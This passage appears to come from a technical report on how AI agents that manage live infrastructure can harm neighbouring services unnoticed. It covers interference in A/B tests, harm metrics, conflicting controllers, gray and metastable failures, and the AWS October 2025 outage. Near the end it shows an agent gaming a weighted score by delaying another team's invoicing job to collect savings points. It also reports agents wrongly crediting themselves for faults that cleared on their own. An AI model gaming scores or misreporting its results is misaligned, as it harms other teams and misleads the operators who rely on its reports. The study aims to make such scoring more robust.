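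### The Netflix experiment

In spring 2020, Netflix limited the bitrate of its video, the amount of data it sends per second of footage, to relieve networks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its traffic fell by 25% in many countries, and congestion eased at some internet providers. But when Spang and colleagues ran an ordinary A/B test of the cap on a very congested network, the capped traffic had 5% lower throughput and 5% longer delays than the uncapped traffic.

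To find out why, they used a pair of 100 Gb/s links between Netflix and one internet provider, both of which filled up at peak hours. During a baseline week with more than five million sessions, most of the 24 metrics they compared did not differ significantly between the links. They then capped 95% of sessions on link 1 and 5% on link 2 for five days, covering about 14 million sessions. This gave them an ordinary A/B test on each link. They could also estimate the total effect, by comparing capped sessions on link 1 with uncapped sessions on link 2, and the spillover, by comparing uncapped sessions on the two links.

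| Metric | A/B tests within each link | Estimated total effect | Spillover onto uncapped sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average throughput | 5% lower in both | 12% higher | 16% higher |
| Minimum round-trip time | 5% and 12% longer | 24% shorter | 27% shorter |
| Delay before a video starts | no significant decrease | 10% shorter | 9% shorter |

Capped and uncapped sessions on the same link waited in the same queue, so they performed about equally. Capping made link 1 congested later in the evening and let it recover earlier, but this benefit only showed up in a comparison with link 2. The A/B test on link 1 got the direction of the effect wrong even though 95% of the link's sessions were capped, so a larger treatment group would not have solved the problem.

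The ordinary A/B tests were reasonably accurate for some metrics. Capping cut the video bitrate by 33%, and both tests came close to that figure because the cap acts on each session directly, whatever the others do. The A/B tests found a 15% reduction in playback interruptions. The comparison between links found 18%, but link 1 already had more interruptions before the experiment, and Spang and colleagues think the real reduction was nearer 20% to 30%. These estimates come from one pair of links at one provider and compare mostly capped with mostly uncapped traffic. They are still strong evidence that an ordinary test can get the direction of an effect wrong on a live system, because the error appeared in millions of real sessions and has a clear mechanism.

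### What better tests cost

One remedy is to apply the change to a whole link or cluster and leave a similar one unchanged, so that treated and untreated users no longer compete for the same resource. It is hard to find two that are separate, congested and alike. Netflix had thousands of links at hundreds of locations, and only two were suitable.

Such a test also yields much less statistical information than its size suggests. Results for sessions on the same link rise and fall together, so the sessions are not independent observations. Spang and colleagues therefore averaged results by the hour and assumed that all sessions in an hour were perfectly correlated. This reduced 14 million sessions, over five days on two links, to at most 240 hourly averages. They describe this assumption as nearly the worst case, and it produced much wider margins of error than an ordinary analysis would have.

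Where there is no matching link, engineers can run a switchback experiment on one system. They divide time into intervals and randomly choose the ones in which almost all traffic will use the new version. In the rest, almost all traffic uses the old one. Spang and colleagues suggest day-long intervals as a cautious start for network algorithms. Shorter intervals give more data, but effects can carry over from one interval to the next, for example when sessions that began under the old version are still running under the new one.

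They used the Netflix data to simulate a switchback experiment and check how well it would have worked, taking capped days from link 1 and uncapped days from link 2. The switchback estimates were close to those from the paired links, and their margins of error always included the paired-link figure. The margins were wider than those from the paired links, partly because the simulation used only half the data.

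The bigger drawback is the waiting time. Suppose engineers count each day as one observation and rely only on the random choice of days. With five days and the change applied on three of them, there are ten possible schedules, so even the most striking result would come up by chance one time in ten. With ten days and the change applied on five, there are 252 schedules, which is enough for a convincing answer if the effect is large. An agent that acts every two minutes, as in SRE-Marathon, has 7,200 turns in those ten days. It can't wait for a switchback after each turn, so operators would have to save these tests for changes that are likely to interfere with other services, such as those that alter how much traffic or memory a service uses.

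Another method requires less extra work because it uses the gradual releases that companies already carry out. As more traffic gets the new version, engineers compare the control group's performance with its performance before the release started. If the control group has become faster or slower, the change may be affecting it, but something else may also have changed at the same time. When Spang and colleagues applied this before-and-after method to baseline data, it gave false alarms for most metrics, probably because weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic. Gradual releases are also biased against changes like pacing that look bad at a small scale, because engineers tend to stop the release before the benefit appears.

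None of these methods removes the conflict between safety and accuracy. Only a test on nearly all the traffic gives an accurate answer, but it exposes nearly everyone on that link or cluster to a change that might be harmful. A small test first is still worthwhile because it can catch a version that crashes, though it can't show that the change helps the system as a whole.

### Judging a change by the harm it does

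Network researchers have argued for decades about when a new congestion-control algorithm is acceptable on an internet that everyone shares. They have usually asked whether it is fair. The standard measure is Jain's fairness index,

J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)² / (N(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²)),

where xᵢ is the throughput of connection i. It equals 1 when all connections get the same amount and falls as the shares become more unequal.

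Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) object in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* that the index can't show who loses. The index, J, is 0.61 whether a new algorithm takes 90 Mbps of a 100 Mbps link and leaves 10 for an existing connection, or takes 10 and leaves 90. In the second case, only the person who chose the new algorithm suffers. Dividing delay into fair shares also makes no sense, since everybody wants as little of it as possible.

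They propose measuring harm instead. Let x be an existing connection's performance when it runs alone, and y its performance once the newcomer arrives. Then

harm = (x − y) / x where more is better, as with throughput, and
harm = (y − x) / y where less is better, as with delay.

In the paper's example, Alice is on a video call that gets 15 Mbps with a delay of 40 milliseconds. Her roommate starts a large download, and the call drops to 10 Mbps with a delay of 50 milliseconds. The download causes a throughput harm of 0.33 and a latency harm of 0.2. The calculation doesn't use the download's own speed.

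Some harm is unavoidable on a shared link, so there has to be a limit. Ware and colleagues' basic rule is that a new algorithm should do no more harm to existing connections than those connections already do to one another. In the earlier network example, a user alone on the link gets 100 units. A second user with one connection reduces that to 50, a harm of 0.5. If the second user opens two connections instead, the first user gets 33.3, a harm of 0.67, and the change fails the test, although Jain's index for the same split is 0.9, which looks fairly good.

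It is harder to turn the rule into an exact threshold. They consider three versions:

- A newcomer may do as much harm as the worst existing traffic does. They reject this as too loose, because a rare disaster would then justify routine damage.
- A newcomer may do only as much harm as existing traffic with the same workload. This is too strict. If large transfers currently squeeze short ones into 25% of the link, short transfers could never claim more.
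- A newcomer may do as much harm as existing traffic of its kind either causes or suffers. They prefer this version, but say it needs more work.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has adopted the general idea. Its current guidance, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, edited by Duke and Fairhurst, is meant to ensure that new algorithms work efficiently and "without harm" on the global internet.

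Harm takes more work to measure than fairness because it needs extra experiments to establish a baseline. In *Is It Really Necessary to Go Beyond A Fairness Metric*, Islam, Hiorth and colleagues (2022) asked whether the extra data were worth collecting. When Cubic competed with the older algorithm Reno, fairness and throughput harm followed almost the same pattern, so measuring throughput harm added little information. Measuring delay harm was more informative, because Cubic affected Reno's delay more than its throughput. Fairness and harm differed more when BBR competed with Cubic. On fast links with long delays, BBR was on average 1.6 times as harmful to Cubic as Cubic was to Reno.

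The measured harm also depends on the length of the test. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, ran one Cubic connection against two connections using BBRv3, a recent version of BBR, on a 200 Mbps link. An equal share would be about 67 Mbps. Cubic averaged 22.7 Mbps over the full three minutes, but only 4.2 Mbps once the connections had settled. Because the expected harm grows with the number of newcomers, the researchers subtract the loss that equal sharing would cause. Zero then means a fair outcome, and a positive number means excess harm. In the two-connection example, the excess is 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17.

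The same study introduces HarmGen, a program that searches for network conditions in which one algorithm does the most harm to another. With 300 experiments, it found levels of harm similar to those from a sweep of 3,500. The usual search for automatically generated infrastructure code looks only for high scores, so a second search could look for the conditions in which a promising candidate does the most harm to other services.

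Services on a live cluster rarely run alone, so operators applying the idea to an agent there would have to use each neighbour's performance just before a change as the baseline. They would also need to track the total loss, because a limit on each change doesn't stop losses from accumulating. Ten changes that each reduce a neighbour's current speed by 10% would leave it with about 35% of its original speed.

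### Controllers that work against each other

The causes of interference are harder to separate when the neighbouring service also has a controller that responds to what it measures. Some of the best-studied cases are in mobile networks. O-RAN is a set of open specifications for building the radio side of a mobile network from different suppliers' parts. Its controller runs small programs called xApps, each of which adjusts settings such as transmit power to improve its own metric. The suppliers may have developed their xApps independently.

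*xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) summarises the three types of conflict that the O-RAN Alliance distinguishes in its specifications. In a direct conflict, several xApps request incompatible changes to the same setting. In an indirect conflict, they change different settings that affect the same metric. In an implicit conflict, they change different settings to improve different metrics but still interfere with each other. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) gives examples of each. Two xApps conflict directly if both set how many blocks of radio capacity a group of users gets. They may conflict indirectly if one sets those blocks while the other sets transmit power, because both settings affect download speed. They may conflict implicitly if one changes a cell's bandwidth, which alters the calculation of how many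 blocks the other can allocate.

Autoscalers can conflict in the same ways. In a direct conflict, one controller might set a service to 15 copies to save money while another sets it to 20 to keep responses fast. They would reverse each other every few minutes, and each controller's own metric would improve right after it acted. A lock would stop them from writing at the same moment, but the operator would still have to decide which goal matters more.

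An indirect conflict can be less obvious. In another invented example, a service does a steady eight cores' worth of work. It has ten copies, and each copy reserves one core and uses 80% of it. One autoscaler adjusts the number of copies to keep use at 80% of the reservation:

new copies = current copies × measured use / target use, rounded up.

A second autoscaler sets each copy's reservation to 1.5 times what the copy uses. It raises the reservation from 1 core to 1.2, so use falls to 67% of the reservation. The first autoscaler calculates 10 × 67/80 = 8.3 and cuts the service to nine copies. Each remaining copy now has more work, so the second autoscaler raises its reservation again and use returns to 67%. The cycle continues until rounding stops it at five copies of 2.4 cores each. The service now reserves 12 cores instead of ten, and a single failure removes a fifth of its capacity instead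 of a tenth. The traffic never changed, and both autoscalers followed their rules. A lock on each setting would not have helped, because the autoscalers never changed the same setting.

Implicit conflicts are the hardest to detect, according to *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025). A reporting job that pushes a web service's data out of the cache would count as one if one controller manages the job's speed and another manages the web service's delay. The boundary between implicit and indirect conflicts isn't sharp, and *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) says the official definitions make the difference hard to understand. The system in Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, separates the two using a catalogue of which settings affect which metrics. If a change harms another xApp's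 metric through a link in the catalogue, the conflict is indirect. If the link is missing, the conflict is implicit. Under this definition, an implicit conflict becomes indirect once engineers understand the link and add it to the catalogue.

Wadud and colleagues tested a direct conflict in a simulated network of 13 base stations and 117 devices. One xApp raises transmit power to help users with weak signals, and another lowers it to save energy. The usual response is to step in at once and favour one of them, but some conflicts pass by themselves, and stepping in then wastes energy. Every half second, their method does the following:

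1. It predicts the weakest signal in the cell after both requests. A rise of 1 decibel in power should strengthen the signal by about 1 decibel.
2. It adds a margin on either side, based on how wrong earlier predictions were. In their worked example the margin is 3.36 decibels.
3. If even the bottom of this range meets the operator's minimum of −95 dBm (a unit of signal strength), it lets both requests through.
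4. If even the top of the range falls short, it steps in and limits the power cut.
5. If the answer is uncertain, it holds back the power cut and waits for the next measurement, up to a maximum number of rounds, after which it steps in.

When it steps in, it looks for the smallest restriction that keeps the signal acceptable. For example, if the signal is −92.5 dBm and one request is for one decibel more while another is for one decibel less, it would allow 14% of the energy-saving cut.

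The method reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%. In simulation, energy efficiency was about the same as with a fixed rule that always favours one xApp, and 2.6% better than with no intervention, which is a modest gain. The operator must also name the metric to protect and supply a tested model of how the setting affects it. Without such a model, the method falls back on the existing policy, so it offers nothing new for implicit conflicts, where nobody knows how the setting affects the metric. The statistical guarantee assumes that future prediction errors resemble past ones, which may not hold when an xApp changes or a new one is added.

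Operators can also check for conflicts before they deploy a program. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes PACIFISTA, a system that runs applications in a sandbox and measures how much they would interfere with each other. PACIFISTA doesn't resolve individual conflicts on the live network. A sandbox could reveal implicit conflicts that nobody thought to list, but only under the conditions it reproduces.

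### When the monitor reports a healthy system

The harmed service's own metrics, accurate in the cases so far, can also be wrong. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines a gray failure as one in which at least one application using a system finds it unhealthy, for example slow or broken, but the system's own failure detector does not. Huang, Guo and colleagues drew on incidents at Azure and wrote that gray failure was behind most cloud incidents in their experience, but they gave no count. Li and Huang made the same case in a 2024 conference talk.

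In one Azure case, a customer's virtual machine lost its network connection shortly after Azure moved it to another host. The program that managed the machines monitored their health through regular "I am alive" messages, or heartbeats. A helper program on the host communicated with the virtual machine locally and relayed its heartbeats, which therefore bypassed the broken network path. They kept arriving, and nothing triggered a repair until the customer complained. An agent that moved the machine and then checked the heartbeat would have recorded the move as successful.

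Another case shows how a small fault can affect nearly everyone. Large data centres have several core switches, so that traffic can go around one that stops. If a switch instead drops a few packets at random, the routing software usually keeps using it. Many services split each request among a large number of servers and wait for almost all of them to answer. With n core switches and m servers per request, the chance that a request passes through one particular switch is

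1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m.

With 16 switches and 100 servers, that probability is 99.8%, so a single bad switch can delay almost every request while the other 15 work perfectly and the bad one still counts as running. Adding switches can make things worse, because it raises the chance that at least one is faulty.

Automatic repair can spread the damage. An Azure storage server was running out of space, but a bug kept this from being reported to the storage manager, which assigned data to servers. The manager kept sending the server data until it crashed. A reboot made the server look healthy again, so the manager sent more data and it crashed again. Eventually a failure detector detected the repeated reboots and removed the server. This reduced total storage and increased the load on the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way. Each reboot seemed to work and, much like the pod restarts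 on ITBench, was a reasonable response to a crash.

Teams can also repair the wrong thing. Azure's virtual machines keep their disks in separate storage clusters, which they reach over the network. When a storage or network fault cut a machine off from its disk, the machine crashed, and the computing cluster's detector could identify the machine as the cause. An agent responsible only for computing would probably have made the same mistake.

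Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring several signs of health instead of a single heartbeat, and sending test traffic that imitates what users do. They also suggest combining reports from many machines, since one machine often can't identify which switch dropped its packets, but thousands of reports may reveal it. However, a cloud provider can't track how every customer uses its system, and too much test traffic adds load to a system that may already be struggling. In the virtual-machine case, the fix could have been fairly simple, because the machine's own network counters fell soon after the move. A manager that read those counters as well as the heartbeat could have detected the fault before the customer reported it.

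## Which harms appear only after the agent has been told it succeeded?

An agent may measure every service its change affects and still approve a harmful change, because the harm has not happened yet when it checks. The damage may build up slowly or occur only under rare conditions. The change may also have used up spare capacity that is needed only when something breaks, or left the system close to an overload that sustains itself once it starts. A canary, the small part of a system that receives a change first, is poor at catching these problems if it runs for only an hour.

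### Slow accumulation

Suppose an agent deploys a new version of a service that leaks memory, meaning that it fails to release some of the memory it reserves. The leak is 50 MB an hour and each container has 2,000 MB to spare, so a container runs out after 40 hours. During a one-hour canary the container loses 50 MB, or 2.5% of its spare memory, and no request fails or slows down. The canary passes and the agent records a success. If it then installs the new version everywhere at once, all the containers will run out of memory at about the same time.

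An hour of data is often too short to distinguish a memory leak from normal growth. An increase of 50 MB an hour would exhaust the memory in 40 hours if it continued, but a healthy program's memory use also climbs after it starts, as it fills its caches.

Frequent changes can hide the leak for much longer. If the agent deploys something every day, each container restarts before it leaks more than about 1,200 MB. The service then fails the first time nobody deploys anything for two days, perhaps over a holiday weekend, when there is no recent change to suspect.

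*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a late fault of this type in an Azure deployment, which Microsoft engineers detected more than 32 hours after it began. The fault affected only a few machines at a time over a long period, with no obvious spike. According to the paper, specific user activity, such as opening a particular directory, usually triggers latent faults like this one.

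The losses that build up across an agent's changes can also be too small to notice individually. A hundred changes that each raise processor use by 0.1% raise it by about 10.5% in total, and an agent that acts every five minutes can make a hundred changes in under nine hours.

### Rare events

If a canary handles 100,000 requests without a failure, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 for the new version. For a service with a billion requests a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. This bound assumes that each request fails independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n requests is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n.

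Real services are harder to judge because some of their requests fail anyway. If one request in 1,000 normally fails, the canary should have about 100 failures, give or take ten, and three more would not stand out. Engineers comparing the old and new versions would need roughly 8.5 million requests on each for even a 50% chance of detecting the difference. A service-level objective of 99.9% would not help, since it allows a million failures in a billion requests. Those 30,000 failures could still be serious, for example if each one lost a customer's data.

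The calculation also assumes that failures occur at random, but many occur only under specific conditions. A canary test on a Tuesday afternoon won't include the month-end billing run, however many requests it handles. If the triggering condition occurs about once a month at unpredictable times, a one-day canary has a 3% chance of including it, and engineers would have to wait about three months for a 95% chance. Creating the condition on purpose is usually better, but engineers can only do this for conditions they have thought of.

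### Lost reserve capacity

The ten spare machines in the earlier example did nothing visible on a normal day, so the agent could give them away and look more efficient. A cache can also hide a loss of spare capacity. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can take 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database receives all 3,000, ten times what it can handle.

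A cost-cutting agent could also create this situation by reducing the database's capacity. Suppose the database can handle all 3,000 requests a second, but because of the cache it gets only 300 and is 10% busy. The agent cuts its capacity to 400. The database is now 75% busy, every request still succeeds, and the bill falls sharply. Months later an engineer restarts the cache, which comes back empty, and the service collapses. Engineers will probably blame the restart, although it would have been harmless before the agent's change.

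The service loses its reserve immediately, even though the failure comes later. An operator can calculate on the first day that an empty cache would send 3,000 requests a second to a database that can handle 400, but nothing in the service's current latency or error rate would prompt anyone to do so.

### Acting before the results arrive

Delay also makes it harder for the agent to learn from its mistakes. If it acts every five minutes and the effects take an hour to appear, it makes about twelve changes before it can judge the first. If the error rate then jumps, the cause could be one of the earlier changes, a combination of them, or something unrelated. Undoing the latest change is a natural response, but it would not help because that change's effects cannot have appeared yet.

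An agent can also credit itself by mistake. SRE-Marathon removes each fault after a few minutes whatever the agent does. Tian and colleagues don't count these removals as repairs, but the agent isn't corrected during the run if it takes credit for one. If it restarts a service just before the fault disappears, it could write in its notes that the restart worked, and restart the same service next time. Many real incidents also end without anyone fixing them, so an agent that keeps notes on production incidents could make the same mistake.

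Delay can make the agent overshoot even when it knows exactly what its changes do. Suppose a service needs 20 copies and has ten. Every five minutes the agent adds a copy if its data show too few and removes one if they show too many, but the data are an hour old. The service has enough copies after 50 minutes, but the data don't show this for another hour, and by then the agent has added twelve more, making 32. It then starts removing copies, but the data don't show the drop to 20 until an hour after it happens, when only eight are left. The number of copies keeps swinging between eight and 32 indefinitely, even though the traffic never changes.

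The agent could avoid this by tracking changes whose effects are not yet visible, if it knows how long the delay is. Otherwise it could wait an hour after each change, which would cut its changes from 288 a day to 24.

A large gaming platform had a real case of oscillation, which Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, reconstructed from an internal incident report. The platform's cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. It listened for heartbeats, and when a server went quiet it put that server to sleep and woke an idle one. The trouble began when some servers crashed:

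1. The remaining servers had to take over the work and became overloaded.
2. The manager began waking idle servers, which took a while because it involved setting up virtual machines.
3. Meanwhile the overloaded servers were too busy to send heartbeats. The manager assumed they had failed and put them to sleep, which took effect almost at once.
4. The new servers finally woke up, found too few others active, became overloaded and stopped sending heartbeats in turn.

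The cycle continued after the crashed servers recovered. Replacing a silent server is sensible, but here the silent servers were still doing useful work.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose delaying the sleep command by more than the wake-up time plus the heartbeat timeout. If a server takes three minutes to wake and the timeout is 30 seconds, the manager should wait more than three and a half minutes. They prove that the new manager recovers from any temporary wave of crashes, assuming that overload ends the moment enough servers are active. Real servers probably need time to work through their backlog, so a practical delay would have to be longer. The drawback is that a faulty server that is still running stays in use for those extra minutes.

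### Overload that keeps itself going

Some overloads continue after their original cause has gone. Engineers treated these as separate problems, with names like "retry storm" and "death spiral", until *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) described them as a single type. The paper defines three states. A stable system has a low enough load to recover from a temporary overload by itself. A vulnerable system can handle its normal load but may not recover from a temporary overload. A system in metastable failure stays overloaded and does very little useful work, even after the triggering event has ended.

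The simplest example is a retry storm. In a small model that Farahbakhsh and colleagues built, a server can process 35 requests per time step and clients send 30. A client resends its request if it has no answer after four steps. Suppose a short surge leaves 200 requests in the queue. Without retries, the server would clear them in 40 steps, because it can process five more requests per step than arrive. But a new request waits nearly six steps, so its client sends a second copy. About 60 requests now arrive per step, the queue grows, waits get longer, and clients send still more copies. The server spends much of its time processing copies of requests it has already answered.

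Before the surge, this server was 86% busy and met every request on time, so an agent checking it would have found nothing wrong. At a capacity of 70 requests per step, a new request would have waited less than three steps during the surge, and its client would not have retried. An agent that had earlier cut the capacity from 70 to 35 would have halved the cost with no visible effect, but it would also have moved the service from a stable state to a vulnerable one. Huang and colleagues point out that operators choose to run systems in the vulnerable state all the time because it is much more efficient. An agent rewarded for efficiency has the same incentive.

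Going back to normal traffic doesn't end the failure. In a conference talk, Charapko (2024) gave the example of a system that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. Once it has collapsed, it recovers only if the load drops below 500, so operators have to turn away a third of their normal traffic. Undoing the change that triggered the failure isn't enough either. Bronson and colleagues therefore regard the feedback loop as the root cause. In a passage that Brooker (2021) quotes, they argue that many triggers can lead to the same failure, so fixing the loop is more likely to prevent future outages.

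Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports, more than 600 according to Huang (2022), and identified 21 metastable failures at companies of many sizes. They also added a case from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. Engineers' mistakes (such as faulty configuration changes) and undetected bugs were triggers in about 45%, and load spikes in about 35%. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures.

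These figures show that an ordinary configuration change can set off a metastable failure, and agents make configuration changes constantly. The figures can't be used to estimate how common these failures are overall, because companies mostly publish reports on severe incidents, and some reports were too vague to classify firmly.

Retry storms have known remedies. In the model, having clients wait longer after each failed attempt is enough. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer having the server handle first attempts before retries, because this stops the storm without making clients wait. Limiting the number of retries doesn't necessarily help, and the limit in the next case is far too high.

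### A retry storm as a test for agents

Clark and colleagues included a retry storm in SREGym. A hotel-booking application receives 3,000 requests a second. Its settings allow only 50 milliseconds for a connection and up to 30 retries. The benchmark then briefly stresses the processors, so that calls between services time out and all the callers retry together.

If every attempt times out and every retry is sent, each request becomes 31 attempts, and the load reaches 93,000 attempts a second. With no pause between retries, the load would reach that rate in about a second and a half. That rate is an upper limit, since some attempts will succeed, but even a small fraction of it could keep the application overloaded after the processor stress has ended.

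SREGym's metastable problems each combine a bad application setting, such as the retry policy, with a limit on resources such as processor time or memory, which leaves the application too little capacity to recover. The limit produces no errors or failed requests of its own, so an agent finds it only by inspecting the deployment's configuration. Clark and colleagues tested STRATUS, Claude Code and Codex running on models from early 2026. The agents usually found the bad setting, which shows up in request traces, but no agent identified both interacting causes in any run. Codex found the resource limit once, but dismissed the bad setting as a consequence of it.

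In some runs, the agent ended the overload by correcting the setting and restarting the affected services. Restarts on ITBench cleared the alerts without repairing anything, but in these runs they were part of the repair because they removed the accumulated retries. If the agent leaves the resource limit in place, though, the application still has little reserve for the next overload.

In another of these problems, a setting makes Go programs clear unused memory far too often, using up scarce processor time. One agent saw that requests between two services took about 300 milliseconds, while the receiving service finished its work in microseconds. It concluded that somebody had added a 150-millisecond network delay in each direction. This fitted the trace well, but there was no such delay. The agent never checked the memory setting, proposed removing a network rule that didn't exist, and left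 the programs overloaded.

These are a handful of problems, and newer models may do better. The failure is still informative because the agents could inspect the whole configuration, including the second cause, but stopped looking once they had found a plausible first one. Clark and colleagues saw the same behavior in other parts of the benchmark.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A measurement can also be correct when a program reads it but wrong by the time the program acts on it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) reports that this happened at the start of a major outage on 19 October 2025. The software responsible was conventional automation following fixed rules, not an AI agent.

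DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One component, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second component, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans independently, so updates continue if one fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

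Late that evening, one Enactor was unusually slow:

1. It checked its plan, which was new at the time, and began working through the list of addresses to update. It had to retry several of them.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second Enactor picked up one of the newest and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then started a routine clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
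4. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had long since gone stale.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. All the network addresses for DynamoDB in the region disappeared.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply another plan, and engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the DNS information at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

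Each step was reasonable by itself, and both Enactors could have reported success. AWS's software updated each address in a single transaction, so two Enactors could not leave it half changed. But the software checked the plan's age earlier, outside that transaction. If it had compared the plans' ages during each update, it could have refused the older plan.

A language-model agent faces the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because it can take a minute or longer to issue a command after taking a measurement. It might check that a server is idle, spend a minute planning, and then shut the server down after another controller has assigned work to it.

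The outage continued after the DNS repair. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a time-limited lease on each of its physical servers, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When the database came back, EC2's management system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the renewals timed out before they finished, and the system queued them again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the description of a metastable failure, since the trigger was gone and the system was still making no progress. Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected hosts, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 EC2 had restored the leases.

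EC2 could then start new virtual machines again, but their network settings arrived late. Machines that weren't yet connected failed the load balancers' health checks, so the load balancers repeatedly removed working equipment from service and returned it when the next check passed. This oscillation overloaded the health-check system, which triggered automatic failovers that removed more capacity. At 9:36 engineers turned off automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped. The whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

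AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks, adjust the rate of incoming work to the length of the queue, and test how EC2's management system recovers. Only the first measure deals with the original fault, while the others are meant to keep automatic responses from making a future failure worse.

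### How large operators look for late regressions

Large operators release changes in stages and keep monitoring them after the early stages have passed. At Azure, a change goes through a test stage, a canary, a pilot and a lightly used region before it reaches busier regions. More than 20% of these rollouts take over 1,000 minutes, which gives engineers time to notice a problem. But when Li and colleagues described Azure, it had more than 300 rollouts a day, and hardware was also failing for unrelated reasons. Their system, Gandalf, therefore has to identify which rollout, if any, caused a fault.

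Gandalf first checks crashes, failed calls and performance data for unusual patterns. It then compares the time and place of each fault with all current rollouts and ranks the likely causes. A classifier decides whether the harm is serious enough to stop the rollout ranked most likely to have caused it. A fast version of this analysis covers the hour before and after each deployment, because most catastrophic faults at Azure appear within an hour. A slower version covers 30 days and uses more complex methods to find latent faults.

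Counting faults after a release does not establish that the release caused them. In one case, containers were failing on more than 200 clusters around the time of an operating-system update, but the failures had started before the update, and the cause was defective firmware. Weekly traffic patterns can also cause false alarms, as they probably did in the Netflix data.

| Type of rollout | Precision (share of alarms that were correct) | Reported recall (share of bad rollouts caught) |
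|---|---|---|
| Software on machines that host customers' virtual machines | 92.4% | 100% |
| Azure's management services | 94.9% | 99.8% |

Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the first group. The 100% recall means no bad rollout in this group led to a high-impact outage. The recall figure excludes less severe harm and any harm that nobody traced to a rollout, which is a particular risk with faults that appear late.

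The 99.8% figure may be the share of all deployments without a missed problem, rather than the share of bad deployments that Gandalf caught. Li and colleagues report two false alarms and two missed problems in more than 1,200 regional deployments, and 1,198 out of 1,200 is 99.8%. If the two false alarms were 5.1% of all alarms, there were about 39 alarms, of which 37 were correct. With two misses, Gandalf would have caught 37 of 39 bad deployments, or about 95%. That would still be a good result, but about one bad deployment in 20 would have got through.

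The method would have more trouble with a fast-acting agent. About 45% of Azure's clusters had more than one deployment a day, so on the rest there was usually no more than one possible cause. An agent that changes a cluster every five minutes produces 288 possible causes a day and 8,640 in Gandalf's 30-day window. Grouping the agent's changes or leaving longer gaps between the risky ones would help.

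Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* later presented Gandalf as part of a wider set of monitoring tools. Meta's ServiceLab system, which Chow, Wang and colleagues described in 2024, tests changes before they reach production to find slowdowns too small to notice in an ordinary release. Engineers can give the old and new versions the same work, which removes much of the variation that hides a small slowdown, but a short test would still miss the 40-hour leak.

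More recent research tries to predict late failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and emulated services to work out when a service is vulnerable to metastable failure. An operator could use such a model to check a proposed capacity cut before an agent makes it, as long as the model includes the relevant feedback loop. In 2021, Bronson and colleagues considered protection against unknown loops an open problem. Farahbakhsh and colleagues have made some progress on it, since the proof for their cluster manager holds even if no one knows that overloaded servers stop sending heartbeats. But the proof covers only failures that begin with servers crashing, and engineers would need a new one for each additional kind of shock.

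## How can the measure of improvement be made harder to game?

To make a score hard to game, an operator has to decide what it measures, who calculates it, what the agent can see or change, and when to score the agent. The operator can also compare the system before and after each task, penalise side effects, and have a second model read the agent's record.

### Weighted sums and hard limits

The company with 100 machines scored its agent on machines freed and on the web service's median latency. Suppose it now adds the nightly invoicing job to the score. The job needs 30 machines for three hours, which is 90 machine-hours of work, and takes proportionally longer with fewer machines. The company might subtract four points for each hour the invoices are late:

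score = machines freed − 4 × hours late.

If the agent leaves the job n of its 30 machines, it earns 30 − n points and the job takes 90/n hours. The score is highest at n = 19, when the agent frees 11 machines and the invoices are about 1.7 hours late every night. This score is 4 points higher than if the agent had left the job alone, because the points for savings outweigh the points deducted for the invoicing team's loss.

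The weights in a sum determine how much of one goal the agent will give up for another. Here the agent leaves the job alone only if an hour's delay subtracts about ten points from the score, and the company would have to recalculate that figure whenever the job changed. A sum can still be appropriate. If the invoices can wait and four points is a reasonable weight for an hour's delay, freeing 11 machines is sensible. But operators rarely know the right weight, and often one team saves money while another waits.

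A hard limit prevents the agent from making up for a missed deadline with savings. Suppose the agent earns a point for each machine it frees but scores zero unless the invoices are ready by six, four hours after the job starts. The search for spot-instance rules treated deadlines the same way. However, the agent now has a reason to use up all the slack. The job needs at least 22.5 machines to finish in four hours, so the agent leaves it 23. The invoices are then ready at 5:55 on a usual night, but late on a night with 3% more of them.

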